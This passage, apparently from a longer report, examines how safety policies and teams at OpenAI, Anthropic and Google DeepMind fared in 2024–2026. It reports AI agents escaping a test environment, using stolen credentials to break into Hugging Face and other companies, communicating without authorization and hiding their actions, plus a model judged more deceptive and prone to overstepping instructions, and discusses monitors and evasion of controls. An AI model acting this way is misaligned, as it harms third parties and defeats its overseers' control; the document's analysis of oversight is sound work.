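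OpenAI set up another group, Mission Alignment, in September 2024 to help employees and the public understand the company's mission. Achiam, the researcher with the $10 million stake, led it. OpenAI disbanded the group in February 2026, moved its six or seven members to other teams and made Achiam the company's "chief futurist". No public dispute preceded the closure, which the company described as routine reorganization. For a group this small, that may be true. Achiam kept a senior title, so accommodation may have protected his position better than it protected the team.

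Formal authority over safety persisted at OpenAI after 2023. Fortune (2024) reports that the board created a Safety and Security Committee less than ten days after the company dissolved Superalignment. At first, Altman was a member and the committee could only make recommendations. In September 2024, he left and OpenAI gave the committee the power to delay a model's release until safety concerns were resolved. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee.

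The committee's power to delay a release suits a safety dispute much better than the board's power to fire Altman did. The committee can hold back one model for a month without making 800 people choose between their directors and their chief executive, and a delay gives Microsoft no reason to hire OpenAI's staff. To use this power, the directors would still have to defy executives they depend on for information, a problem McCauley complained about in 2023. In late 2025 Kolter declined to tell a reporter whether the committee had ever stopped a release, because its proceedings are confidential.

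## Anthropic's revisions of its own safety policy

In 2021 a group of researchers left OpenAI after a dispute with its executives and founded Anthropic, saying they would put safety first. One of them, Dario Amodei, is its chief executive. The safety teams at Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had to persuade executives who had other priorities, but Anthropic's executives warn that AI could be catastrophic, so a strict safety team there should have less to fear from them. Anthropic is therefore a good test of whether a safety standard holds when safety advocates are in charge.

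Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also gives formal authority to one safety official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decides jointly with the chief executive whether a risk assessment is good enough for development or release to go ahead. Employees can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and the company promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to keep former staff from raising safety concerns.

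### Thresholds, safeguards and pauses

The Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary set of rules for catastrophic risks, which Anthropic first published in September 2023. Until early 2026 it worked roughly like this:

1. Anthropic named capability thresholds, meaning abilities that would make a model much more dangerous. One was the ability to give significant help to someone with basic scientific training who wanted to make a biological weapon.
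2. For each threshold, it specified safeguards, which it grouped into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 includes filters that block help with such weapons. It also includes security measures to stop thieves from copying the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.
3. It tested its models regularly to see how close they were to a threshold.
4. If a model was going to cross a threshold before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training or releasing such models until they were.

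The last step made this a strict position. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. However, Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not keep to similar ones.

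Anthropic's website lists eight versions of the policy up to May 2026. The table shows the main changes to the rules on pausing, security and approval. A dash means no important change.

| Version | When Anthropic would pause | Security | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | When safeguards fall behind its models' abilities | Lists of controls for each safety level | The board approves changes to the policy |
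| 2.0, October 2024 | Same promise, but the ability to self-replicate no longer triggers ASL-3 | – | The board no longer approves the tests in advance |
| 2.1, March 2025 | – | Clarifies which thresholds need more than ASL-3 | – |
| 2.2, May 2025 | – | ASL-3 no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | – |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Only in certain situations that depend on competitors | Protection against the strongest attackers becomes advice to the whole industry | The board and an outside trust must approve going ahead if the case rests on what rivals are doing |
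| 3.1, April 2026 | Adds that Anthropic is free to pause whenever it sees fit | – | – |
| 3.2, April 2026 | – | – | The trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Revises the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons | – | – |

### How Anthropic dropped the promise to pause

Until February 24, 2026, every version of Anthropic's safety policy committed the company to keeping its models' risks acceptable whatever anyone else did. The new version separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For the most dangerous abilities, it moves that standard into the recommendations, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund call the new version the policy's most significant update yet.

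Anthropic's policy still includes two promises to delay, both of which depend on competitors. Anthropic will delay a highly capable model if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, for as long as it thinks it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it can't yet match its competitors' safeguards and there is strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can show that catastrophic risk is contained. Neither promise applies to a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. That is the most likely situation, since Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

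The company said its reason was a collective action problem: if it paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said it had learned a lot about the policy's benefits and shortcomings from using it for more than two years.

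Critics thought Anthropic had given up the part of its policy that mattered. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz says the company now relies on arguments it finds reasonable instead of hard commitments. He credits it for saying so openly, because he thinks officially breaking a commitment shows more integrity than silently breaking it later.

Anthropic's reason also fits poorly with Amodei's theory of how the company does good. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "race to the top" in which other companies copy Anthropic's responsible practices, partly because they lose job candidates to Anthropic. If companies do copy these practices, they might also have copied a credible promise to pause. The best reply is that a competitor gives up little by adopting a new kind of safety report but could lose the lead by pausing.

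Amodei now wants governments to solve the collective action problem. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei has called for blocking the training or release of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. This is close to Anthropic's old promise, but it would bind all developers.

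Anthropic removed the promise in one public step. This doesn't fit the erosion argument, in which a standard weakens through many small concessions, as NASA's O-ring standard did through the normalization of deviance. The employee who led the drafting had pushed for the change for about a year, and commercial managers did not impose it on reluctant safety staff. People who took catastrophic risk seriously lowered the standard themselves because of what they expected other companies to do, which doesn't fit the sidelining argument either.

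### The security standard

Changes to the security standard look more like drift. Before May 2025, the only thieves ASL-3 security did not have to stop were highly sophisticated insiders working under a foreign state's influence. On May 14, version 2.2 of the policy widened this exception to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic called this a minor revision. Eight days later, it activated ASL-3 for the first time when it released Claude Opus 4.

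So Anthropic narrowed the standard just before having to meet it. The change may have been sensible, because a skilled employee who already has access is extremely hard to stop, and a standard that nobody can meet doesn't protect anything. But when Anthropic wrote the earlier version, it must have known how hard insiders are to stop. Mowshowitz complains of "silently changing the RSP right before a release". If he means this episode, "silently" is a little unfair, since Anthropic published and logged the change.

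Version 3.0 made a bigger change. It recommends that the industry as a whole adopt security roughly equal to RAND's SL4 for models that could help experts create new biological weapons or dramatically speed up AI research. SL4 is the fourth of five levels defined by the research organization RAND, and is meant to withstand most attacks by the leading state hackers. Anthropic's own plan for models that could help create such weapons is to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses. For models that could speed up AI research, it promised ambitious security research projects, which it had launched by April, and thorough logging of its AI development.

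Anthropic said a specific list of controls for future models had proved too rigid, so it would instead ask for a strong argument that the risk was low. An argument can cover threats that nobody listed in advance, but it is harder for outsiders to check. They can see whether a company has installed a control, but they may never agree on whether an argument is strong.

### Who can change the rules

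Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors and has no financial stake in it. This process has changed little since 2023. Under the policy, the trust cannot veto a change, so the people who make a commitment can also withdraw it.

Oversight of particular decisions has changed more. In 2024 the board stopped approving tests in advance because Anthropic found that its most accurate tests changed too often for this to be practical. Since February 2026 the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have normally approved each risk report and told the board and the trust afterwards. They need explicit approval from both bodies if they want to go ahead mainly because rivals' models pose similar risks anyway, so the argument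 that is easiest to abuse gets the most independent check. In April the trust also gained the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers.

Some critics think better internal oversight doesn't address the main problem. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the AI industry should police itself at all. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when it proposed how fast the industry should go.

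### Where Anthropic became stricter

Anthropic activated ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the biological weapons threshold, though it had not established that the model had done so. This put the burden of proof on anyone arguing that the model was safe. Thiokol's managers did the reverse the night before the Challenger launch, when they expected their engineers to prove that launching was unsafe.

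The company did something similar in February 2026, when it published a report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. The policy required this kind of analysis only once a model had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. The company had concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult".

A company can activate a safeguard but fail to apply it everywhere. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that the filters were missing from contractors' exchanges with Anthropic's models for 11 months. This was decoupling, but Anthropic disclosed it to the public in its August *Risk Report* (2026) and downgraded its own February verdict because of it.

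According to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), Anthropic also used the August report to raise its rating of the risk that its models would tamper with an organization's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low". It did so after finding that Claude models had broken into other organizations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

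Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company found these cases. Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts and disclosed three incidents on July 30. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with the evaluator METR, its staff noticed some that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. They then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

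METR published two reviews of the August report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but redacted nothing. For *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026), METR had much more non-public data and the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. But it was more inclined than Anthropic to think that they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, a question Anthropic had found very difficult in February.

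### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, days after Jacob Coxon publicly resigned, Amodei called for slower progress in AI capabilities in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He also committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators with about as much access as an employee. Within a week, the company had chosen the consulting firm Accenture. Each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive similar access and would publish its conclusions.

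Embedded evaluators can watch a model during training, follow the decisions about it and talk to staff, so they are much better placed to notice drift than a reviewer who gets a finished report.

The evaluators' weakness is their source of funding. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic is paying Accenture even though Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better. NASA had a similar arrangement before the Columbia accident, when the shuttle program paid for its own safety services. The evaluators also have no formal authority to stop anything, because Anthropic describes their job as assessing, verifying and reporting.

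### The delayed training run

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying the delay will last at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted better security for the model's weights and more time to improve the model's alignment. Amodei says no incident prompted the decision.

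The six-week delay is the best evidence that Anthropic's standard still affects what it does. The delay mattered because competitors were only a few months behind and Anthropic had gone public just 11 days earlier, in the largest initial public offering on record. But the $81 billion it raised made the delay easier to afford, and Anthropic could end the delay early more easily than if it had promised it.

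The delay is weaker evidence about a safety team's influence, because Amodei presents it as the company's decision and doesn't say who asked for it or whether anyone objected. Still, under the erosion argument a safety team ends up approving everything, but nine months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, the company was holding back its next model.

### Zarkesh's letter

Shaya Zarkesh worked at Anthropic from October 2024 until about August 2026, first on training models to use computers and later leading a research infrastructure team. He thinks good intentions made the company's standards slip. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) describes three stages in Anthropic's strategy. At first the company was unsure whether it should do research on making models more capable at all. It then decided to stay near the frontier without speeding it up. Eventually it came to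 believe it should push toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones.

He joined more than three years after the founding, so his account of the first stage must be secondhand. He is a better witness to the later atmosphere, in which he says the bar was high for any decision that might make Anthropic fall behind. He cites two examples of safety policies that gave way to competitive pressure. Anthropic ended its promise to pause, and it reversed a decision to stop letting some business customers opt out of having their data stored.

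Zarkesh explains the shift without accusing anyone of greed. If employees believe that Anthropic is more careful than its competitors, they have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and this can justify compromises on safety. The company then has an incentive to think badly of its competitors, because its own speed is harder to defend if they are trustworthy. He noticed how much this had affected his own reasoning only after he left.

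His argument applies to version 3.0, which rests on a forecast that other developers will be careless. Anthropic may be right about them, but that forecast is much more convenient for it than the opposite one. The letter is also the closest thing in any of these cases to inside testimony for step 4 of the erosion argument, in which people come to believe in their own concessions. However, Zarkesh didn't work on a safety team, and people who leave a company have reasons to see its faults. He gives Anthropic "a great deal of credit" for the evaluators, the delayed training run and moving many researchers from capabilities to safety.

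### Learning or drift?

Anthropic can reasonably defend changing its rules. It wrote them in 2023 for models that didn't exist yet, and some of its guesses were wrong. It had planned to require ASL-3 for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help, but later decided that the abilities it had in mind did not call for such strong safeguards. It had also required full tests every three months, which led staff to favor frequent tests over thorough ones. Keeping such rules would waste effort that could go into reducing real dangers. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind argues more broadly against binding commitments.

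This defense works better for the thresholds and tests than for the promise to pause. New facts about models can show that an ability is less dangerous than people feared, or that a test measures the wrong thing. They don't show that it is acceptable to go ahead when an ability is dangerous and the safeguards aren't ready, so Anthropic needed an argument about its competitors to justify that.

Three questions can help show whether the revisions reflect learning or drift. Did the company justify each change with new evidence about the danger? Did it make the change before or after the old rule became inconvenient? Over several years, have some changes tightened the policy and others loosened it?

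| What Anthropic did | Direction | Its reason | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped treating self-replication as a trigger for ASL-3, October 2024 | Looser | It no longer thought these abilities needed such strong safeguards | In a review after the policy's first year |
| Allowed six months between full tests instead of three, October 2024 | Looser | Rushed tests were less thorough | After a round of tests finished three days late |
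| Excluded more insiders from ASL-3 security, May 2025 | Looser | It called the revision minor | Eight days before activating ASL-3 |
| Activated ASL-3, May 2025 | Stricter | It could not rule out that the model needed it | At the launch of Claude Opus 4 |
| Dropped the promise to pause, February 2026 | Looser | Pausing alone could make the world less safe | Two weeks after reporting that a threshold was hard to rule out |
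| Embedded outside evaluators, fall 2026 | Stricter | The public can't see the information behind its decisions | Days after a prominent resignation |
| Delayed a training run, November 2026 | Stricter | It wanted better security and alignment | Around the time of its stock market debut |

The change on self-replication looks most like learning and the change on insiders most like drift, but the removal of the promise to pause is harder to classify. That February, Anthropic was struggling to rule out that it had crossed a threshold. Crossing it would have required a written safety case, which the company was already preparing, and would not by itself have forced a pause. Anthropic removed the promise before it had to keep it. But its own estimate of the danger was not falling at the time, and six months later it raised one of its risk ratings, so the change was not a response to evidence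 about the danger.

The timing of a revision can mislead, because a company with foresight can remove a rule long before it becomes inconvenient. Counting how many revisions were stricter or looser can also mislead, because many small improvements may not make up for one large loss. Since 2025, most of the lasting changes that made Anthropic's policy stricter have been about what the company discloses and who reviews it, while the main changes that loosened the policy have been about when the company must stop. Disclosure makes drift easier to notice, but someone still has to act on what is disclosed.

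The delayed training run will be a useful test of whether Anthropic's standard still holds. If Anthropic publishes the security and alignment standard it set for the new model, and METR confirms that the company met it before training began, the delay will have worked like the old promise. Outsiders will learn much less if training starts in January simply because six weeks have passed.

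## Google DeepMind's case for working within the company's constraints

Rohin Shah thinks that Anthropic made a mistake by filling the first version of its safety policy with strong promises, and that it was probably right to weaken many of them later. He said so in an interview with Rob Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast, recorded on December 4, 2025, less than three months before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. He was speaking for himself, not Google. Shah's team has to get safety measures into Gemini, Google's main AI model, but can only advise. His interview and an earlier one with Neel Nanda give an unusually full defense of accommodation by people who practice it. Both men think a safety team achieves more by understanding what limits its colleagues than by fighting them, and neither would say that he lowers his standards.

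### A company that can only change a few things at once

Shah told 80,000 Hours that people who worry about AI tend to see the companies as adversaries, but would do better to see them as apathetic. He doesn't mean this quite literally, since DeepMind paid for a safety team long before it had to. But Google must produce a single set of model weights that meets perhaps a hundred requirements at once. Gemini has to be safe, but it also has to follow instructions, respond quickly and speak many languages, and a change meant to improve one of these can unexpectedly damage another.

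Suppose a safety change has an independent 1% chance of harming each of 99 other requirements. The chance that it harms at least one is then 1 − 0.99⁹⁹, or about 63%. Even engineers who want a safer model would have good reason to be wary of the change.

Each change therefore takes a lot of checking, and the company can make only a few at a time. Shah advises anyone who wants a change to spell out exactly what to do and why it won't hurt anything else. For example, he would be fairly easy to persuade with a training dataset that clearly improved one safety measure without harming three others that it seemed likely to harm. Adding filters outside the model is easier still, because it doesn't change the weights.

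Shah's argument differs from the sidelining argument, in which a team runs out of goodwill. In Shah's account, engineering time is scarce, so even a team that everyone liked would get only a few changes. This limit is a reason to rank requests carefully, but not to accept a lower standard for what is safe to release.

It also puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the model to be safer. This is reasonable when a company is choosing among possible improvements, but it would be dangerous as a rule for deciding whether to launch, as it was at Thiokol before the Challenger accident.

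### How to get a safety measure adopted

In an interview recorded in July 2025 and released that September, Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he once assumed a large company would already be doing everything profitable and would block everything else, leaving a safety team with little to do. He now thinks this is badly wrong, because companies generally employ nobody to search the whole organization for missed opportunities, and machine learning engineers prefer fixing current problems to predicting future ones. Many useful safety measures go undone even though no one objects to them.

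According to Nanda, the people who decide what goes into a frontier model care about four things:

- whether the measure solves a problem they care about
- what side effects it has, such as a monitor that blocks harmless requests
- how much it adds to the cost of running the model
- how much work it makes for other teams

People often forget how hard it is to change shared code. Nanda imagines that his team has found the concept "be ethical" inside Gemini and wants to turn it up. This would take very little extra computation, but someone would have to alter highly optimized code that many teams share, and each team would have to check whether the change broke anything of theirs. Teams would object much less to a separate program that only reads the model's output.

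Nanda also looks for allies who want the same technique for a different reason. If product staff adopt a monitor to catch ordinary mistakes, the safety team can later ask for a small addition to check for deception, since the infrastructure and precedent already exist. It also helps if the safety team has already written the code. Some bank risk managers gained influence in a similar way, by building tools.

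The drawback is that a safety measure with no commercial use may never win support within the company. Nanda acknowledges that leaving safety to commercial incentives would produce rushed fixes and neglect less proven methods. But he also thinks that safety work with no path to making models more useful is probably bad safety work, with exceptions such as evaluations. A team that followed this rule too closely could end up like the ethics workers who pursued only the problems that product managers cared about.

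One of Nanda's remarks supports the erosion argument. He says it takes him active effort to keep a view very different from those of the people around him, and he advises anyone who finds this as hard as he does, or harder, not to join a company with little interest in safety. His own views may be less at risk at DeepMind, which Wiblin called quite safety-focused, but a team that works by building alliances spends a lot of time with people who want to launch.

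### The case against binding commitments

Shah uses "commitment" to mean a promise to do something in the future and not change one's mind. He objects to commitments partly because safety research changes too quickly. Two or three years before the interview, many researchers wanted to add more writing about AI alignment to models' training data so that the models could help with alignment research. Researchers would now rather filter such writing out. A model trained on writing about malicious AI may learn to imitate it, and one trained on its developers' detailed plans for controlling it can evade those controls more easily. A company that had promised to include the material would now be stuck with a harmful policy.

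Shah's biggest objection is that a company can get out of a commitment it made in a blog post if it wants to. He gave Anthropic's softened policy as an example. Critics called the first version of Google's policy, the Frontier Safety Framework, weak because it never used the word "commit". Shah thinks it gave the public a more accurate idea of what Google would do, and on this point he trusts Google more than Anthropic or OpenAI.

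The training data example is an argument against promising to use a particular method. It is less convincing as an argument against promising not to release a model until certain dangers are under control, because that promise leaves the company free to change its methods. Shah is more sympathetic to broad commitments, but thinks even these can backfire. For instance, a promise to share information with outside evaluators might require Google to send details about dangerous weapons to an organization with weaker security than its own.

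His better argument is that companies will break their promises, and Anthropic's record supports it. But a broken promise leaves evidence, and Anthropic's critics knew what they had lost in February 2026 because they could compare the new text with the old. A company that promises little can lower its standard without changing any published text, so Google's caution about making promises makes it more predictable but doesn't show that its standard is high.

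As a substitute, Shah would prefer expert scrutiny, in which third-party evaluators get enough access to audit a company's practices in detail and publish a report, probably with some redactions. He doubted that this was feasible in the political climate of late 2025, though less than a year later Anthropic began giving evaluators access. His second choice is a detailed public scorecard such as AI Lab Watch, which one researcher, Zach Stein-Perlman, runs by reading the companies' safety documents line by line.

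### What the team can show

Shah and Nanda describe three kinds of protection at DeepMind:

- **Launch conditions.** Before every launch, Google tests whether the model will do things like help write a suicide note or incite violence. Shah says it won't launch a model whose results are bad enough.
- **The Frontier Safety Framework.** This sets levels of dangerous ability at which Google plans to have protections ready, with warning levels below them. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the warning level for helping with cyberattacks, and Nanda says this created a lot of interest in preparing protections. He calls such events "managed crises", because they create urgency before anyone gets hurt.
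- **Monitoring.** The team plans to treat Google's own AI agents as insiders who might be hostile. Each agent would have its own identity and few permissions, another program would read its reasoning, and people would check the most suspicious cases.

The launch tests come closest to formal authority, since a bad score can stop a release. However, they cover everyday harms, and Shah gave no example of a release they had stopped. The monitoring was still at an early stage when he spoke, and he corrected Wiblin for calling it a commitment.

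Under the framework, Google doesn't always test a new model for catastrophic abilities before releasing it and may rely on tests of the previous model, because the warning levels leave a margin for improvement. Shah argues that tying tests to a launch date rewards fast testing. Relying on earlier tests is safe as long as no model improves by more than the margin between one test and the next, and he expects progress to be smooth enough for that. He also thinks AI will probably not develop catastrophic goals of its own, though he finds the danger plausible enough to work on. Someone who thought disaster was likely could accept everything he says about Google and still want a veto.

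When Shah thinks something is wrong, he goes to his manager, Anca Dragan. If she agrees, she raises it with the next level of management and recommends against launching. Dragan used to head safety and now co-leads post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a usable product. This gives the safety team a powerful ally, but like Mira Murati at OpenAI, she is also responsible for releasing models.

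DeepMind used to survey its researchers about AI risk and ask what had changed their minds. As Shah remembers it, all but one named an advance in AI capabilities, such as the release of GPT-4. The safety team's arguments seem to have changed few minds. This fits Nanda's strategy of having solutions ready for when events make colleagues want them, but it also means the team's influence may depend more on events than on its good relations.

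### The founders' attempt to leave Google

DeepMind's founders once sought much more than an advisory role. After Google bought the company in 2014, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman tried to make it independent again. According to Sebastian Mallaby's account in Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), they persuaded the investor Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion, and lawyers and bankers pressed Google for three years to let DeepMind go, but Google refused.

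The founders were far more valuable to Google than any safety researcher, and they negotiated patiently and in private. Their failure to win independence suggests that good relations can persuade a company to make changes that require little sacrifice, but not to give up control. It is weaker evidence about ordinary safety requests, because Google would have lost its best-known AI lab. Legal independence would not necessarily have protected anyone either, as OpenAI's directors found in 2023.

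After that, DeepMind's autonomy depended largely on Hassabis's standing. Shah cites him as evidence that the company cares about safety, since it was one of his reasons for founding DeepMind. But in August 2026 Hassabis gave up day-to-day control. *Alphabet Restructures AI Leadership; Demis Hassabis Takes Top Scientist Role* (2026) reports that he said AGI was "close at hand" and that stepping back would let him concentrate on its broader development. His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, reports directly to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (Nolan, 2026) describes engineers who fear that the firewall between DeepMind and Google is breaking down. Google disputes this and says that DeepMind keeps its research autonomy.

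The change came at a bad time for anyone asking for delays, because Google's best available model was behind those of several rivals, and within a few months the company had lost prominent researchers to OpenAI and Anthropic. If the safety team keeps its influence, that will be good evidence that the influence didn't depend only on the favor of a single executive.

### The dispute over Gemini's safety reports

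Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish safety documentation for it until weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking an international safety pledge it had signed at a summit in Seoul the year before. Google said it was keeping its commitments. If the legislators were right, the episode weakens Shah's claim that Google's caution makes its word more reliable. It also involves the model whose cyber warning Nanda counts as a success for the framework.

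The report on Gemini 3 Pro came out at the same time as the model, but Zvi Mowshowitz thought Google was hiding inconvenient information in it. Wiblin put several of his complaints to Shah.

One was about cyberattacks, where Google reported that the model had solved 11 of 12 challenges, in at least one case through a shortcut the testers had not intended. Shah replied that Google had counted the shortcut as a success, which made the model look more dangerous. But to conclude that the model was below the dangerous level, Google had also relied on a second test, for which it published no figures. Shah said the test was good enough to support the conclusion but still changing too much to describe in detail. Wiblin pointed out that this would look convenient to a cynic.

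Another complaint was that the bar seems to rise whenever a model gets close to it. Shah said that Google had made its tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons more rigorous between Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3, after seeing where the models were becoming capable. He admitted that outsiders would find it hard to tell this kind of learning from moving the goalposts. Google published too little about the new tests for outsiders to judge whether they were stricter, so the questions that help to classify Anthropic's revisions don't settle this case.

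Shah thinks the critics want too much from these reports. In his view, a report formally records that Google has judged a model safe, and the details belong in research papers. When policy specialists tell him they value the details, he asks whether they have read the relevant paper, and most have never heard of it. He is happy for people to judge DeepMind on work that makes AI safer, but refuses requests to "pay costs to signal allegiance" to people worried about extinction.

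He is right that a company can spend a thousand hours on a useless test just to say that it did. But a detailed report does more than signal allegiance. Wiblin argued that outsiders have to predict how Google will behave when a model is really dangerous, and can only go by how open it is now.

### What lost influence would look like

If an accommodating team lost its influence, its members would probably still attend meetings, publish papers and speak well of their colleagues. Most of what outsiders can see is therefore consistent with the team having either kept its influence or lost it.

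| What outsiders see | If the team has influence | If it has lost influence |
|---|---|---|
| No public disputes | Executives take its advice in private | It has stopped objecting, or nobody listens |
| A model that misses its release date | The team asked for more time | The engineers had trouble with the model |
| A short safety report | Staff spent their time on more useful work | The team could not get the time or permission to write more |
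| A revised test for dangerous abilities | The team understands the danger better | The old test had become inconvenient |
| Monitors that also improve the product | The team is preparing for more serious uses | It has given up on measures that don't sell |

By mid-August 2026, Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release dates, and Nolan doesn't connect the delays with safety. A safety team could have caused one of the delays or had nothing to do with any of them.

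Outsiders can also see failure where there is none. Gemini was easy to trick into breaking its rules, and for a while critics took this as proof that companies could not control their models. Shah says that DeepMind had not tried to make Gemini harder to trick, because it didn't think the models of the time could help anyone do serious harm. It began trying once the models became more capable.

The auditors Shah recommends could record how often his team asked for a delay or a change and what Google did each time. That record would still leave out requests the team never made because it expected Google to refuse. To find those, auditors would have to ask team members privately, before each launch, what they would change if the decision were theirs.

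## Staff pressure and dismissals at OpenAI in 2026

Rohin Shah takes his disagreements with Google to his manager, but many OpenAI employees disagreed with their employer in public throughout the summer and fall of 2026, with mixed results. On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a new model because of poor safety results. Three days later, news broke that it had dismissed three safety researchers. Both cases involved the same executives and commercial pressures, which makes comparing what outspoken staff gained and lost at OpenAI easier than comparing teams at different companies.

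### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, had escaped from a testing environment. The agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to get information for a task. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents also hacked other companies that summer, communicated with each other without authorization and tried to hide what they had done. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine its internal records of the Hugging Face attack. The two organizations published a report in late August but called their investigation "brief".

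*OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter to OpenAI from 20 House Democrats. Citing The New York Times, the lawmakers wrote that two employees had warned executives months before the break-in that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

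In late October OpenAI said that it had run its new monitors on a replay of the Hugging Face attack and that they had raised an alarm more than 30 hours ahead. A known attack is easier to catch, but the result suggests the two employees were right to want better monitoring.

They had raised a specific problem with the people who could fix it, and it made no visible difference. After July, the same complaint was much harder to dismiss. This makes it harder to claim that staff pressure changed OpenAI that summer, because the break-in gave employees a reason to push for change and also gave executives a reason to change course on their own.

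### The pacing letter and the state bills

Later in July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They wanted companies to slow the development of the most advanced AI so that safety work could catch up. The three dismissed researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, put the number of signers from OpenAI at 394 in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their letter to the company's safety oversight bodies.

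Jasmine Wang, one of the three, had coined the term "pacing" at OpenAI. By September the company was calling for AI development to be "paced", and Anthropic's Dario Amodei had put the word in the title of an essay. A safety employee's term had become company policy language within a few months, which is some evidence that staff influenced how executives talked about the problem. But this language commits a company to little, since a call for the whole industry to slow down doesn't oblige anyone to slow down first.

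OpenAI's support for state legislation was more concrete. Curi reports that the company backed an Illinois transparency bill and, at the last minute, a California bill on independent audits. Staff credit their own pressure for this. OpenAI's spokesperson acknowledged "a lot of debate" inside the company but attributed the support to what OpenAI sees in its own technology.

These explanations overlap, because the employees who wanted regulation were often the first to see the technology. Some sources close to the companies gave Curi a less flattering explanation, that executives had come to see some regulation as inevitable and wanted to shape it in their favor. A company that endorses a bill at the last minute may have lost an argument with its staff or concluded that the bill would pass anyway. OpenAI's internal discussions before the endorsement would help settle which explanation is right,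 but they are private.

### Brockman's donation

In September, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a political group that supports the AI industry. Some researchers had openly criticized the group.

The link to staff pressure is closer for the donation than for the state bills, because Brockman cancelled the donation after researchers objected to the specific group it was meant for. OpenAI's explanation for its policy positions also fits less well here, since a company can't learn from testing its models how much its president should give to a political group. However, voters were turning against AI, and the donation would have looked odd beside OpenAI's new support for state regulation. Brockman might have cancelled it for either reason even if his colleagues hadn't objected.

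Cancelling the donation was also an easy concession. It didn't delay a product or cost the company any revenue, and Brockman can change his mind later, so it doesn't show that staff could stop a launch.

### The model OpenAI scrapped

OpenAI cancelled its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model performed poorly on alignment tests, according to Jackson's (2026) summary in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*. It was more deceptive than its predecessors and more likely to overstep its instructions to complete a task.

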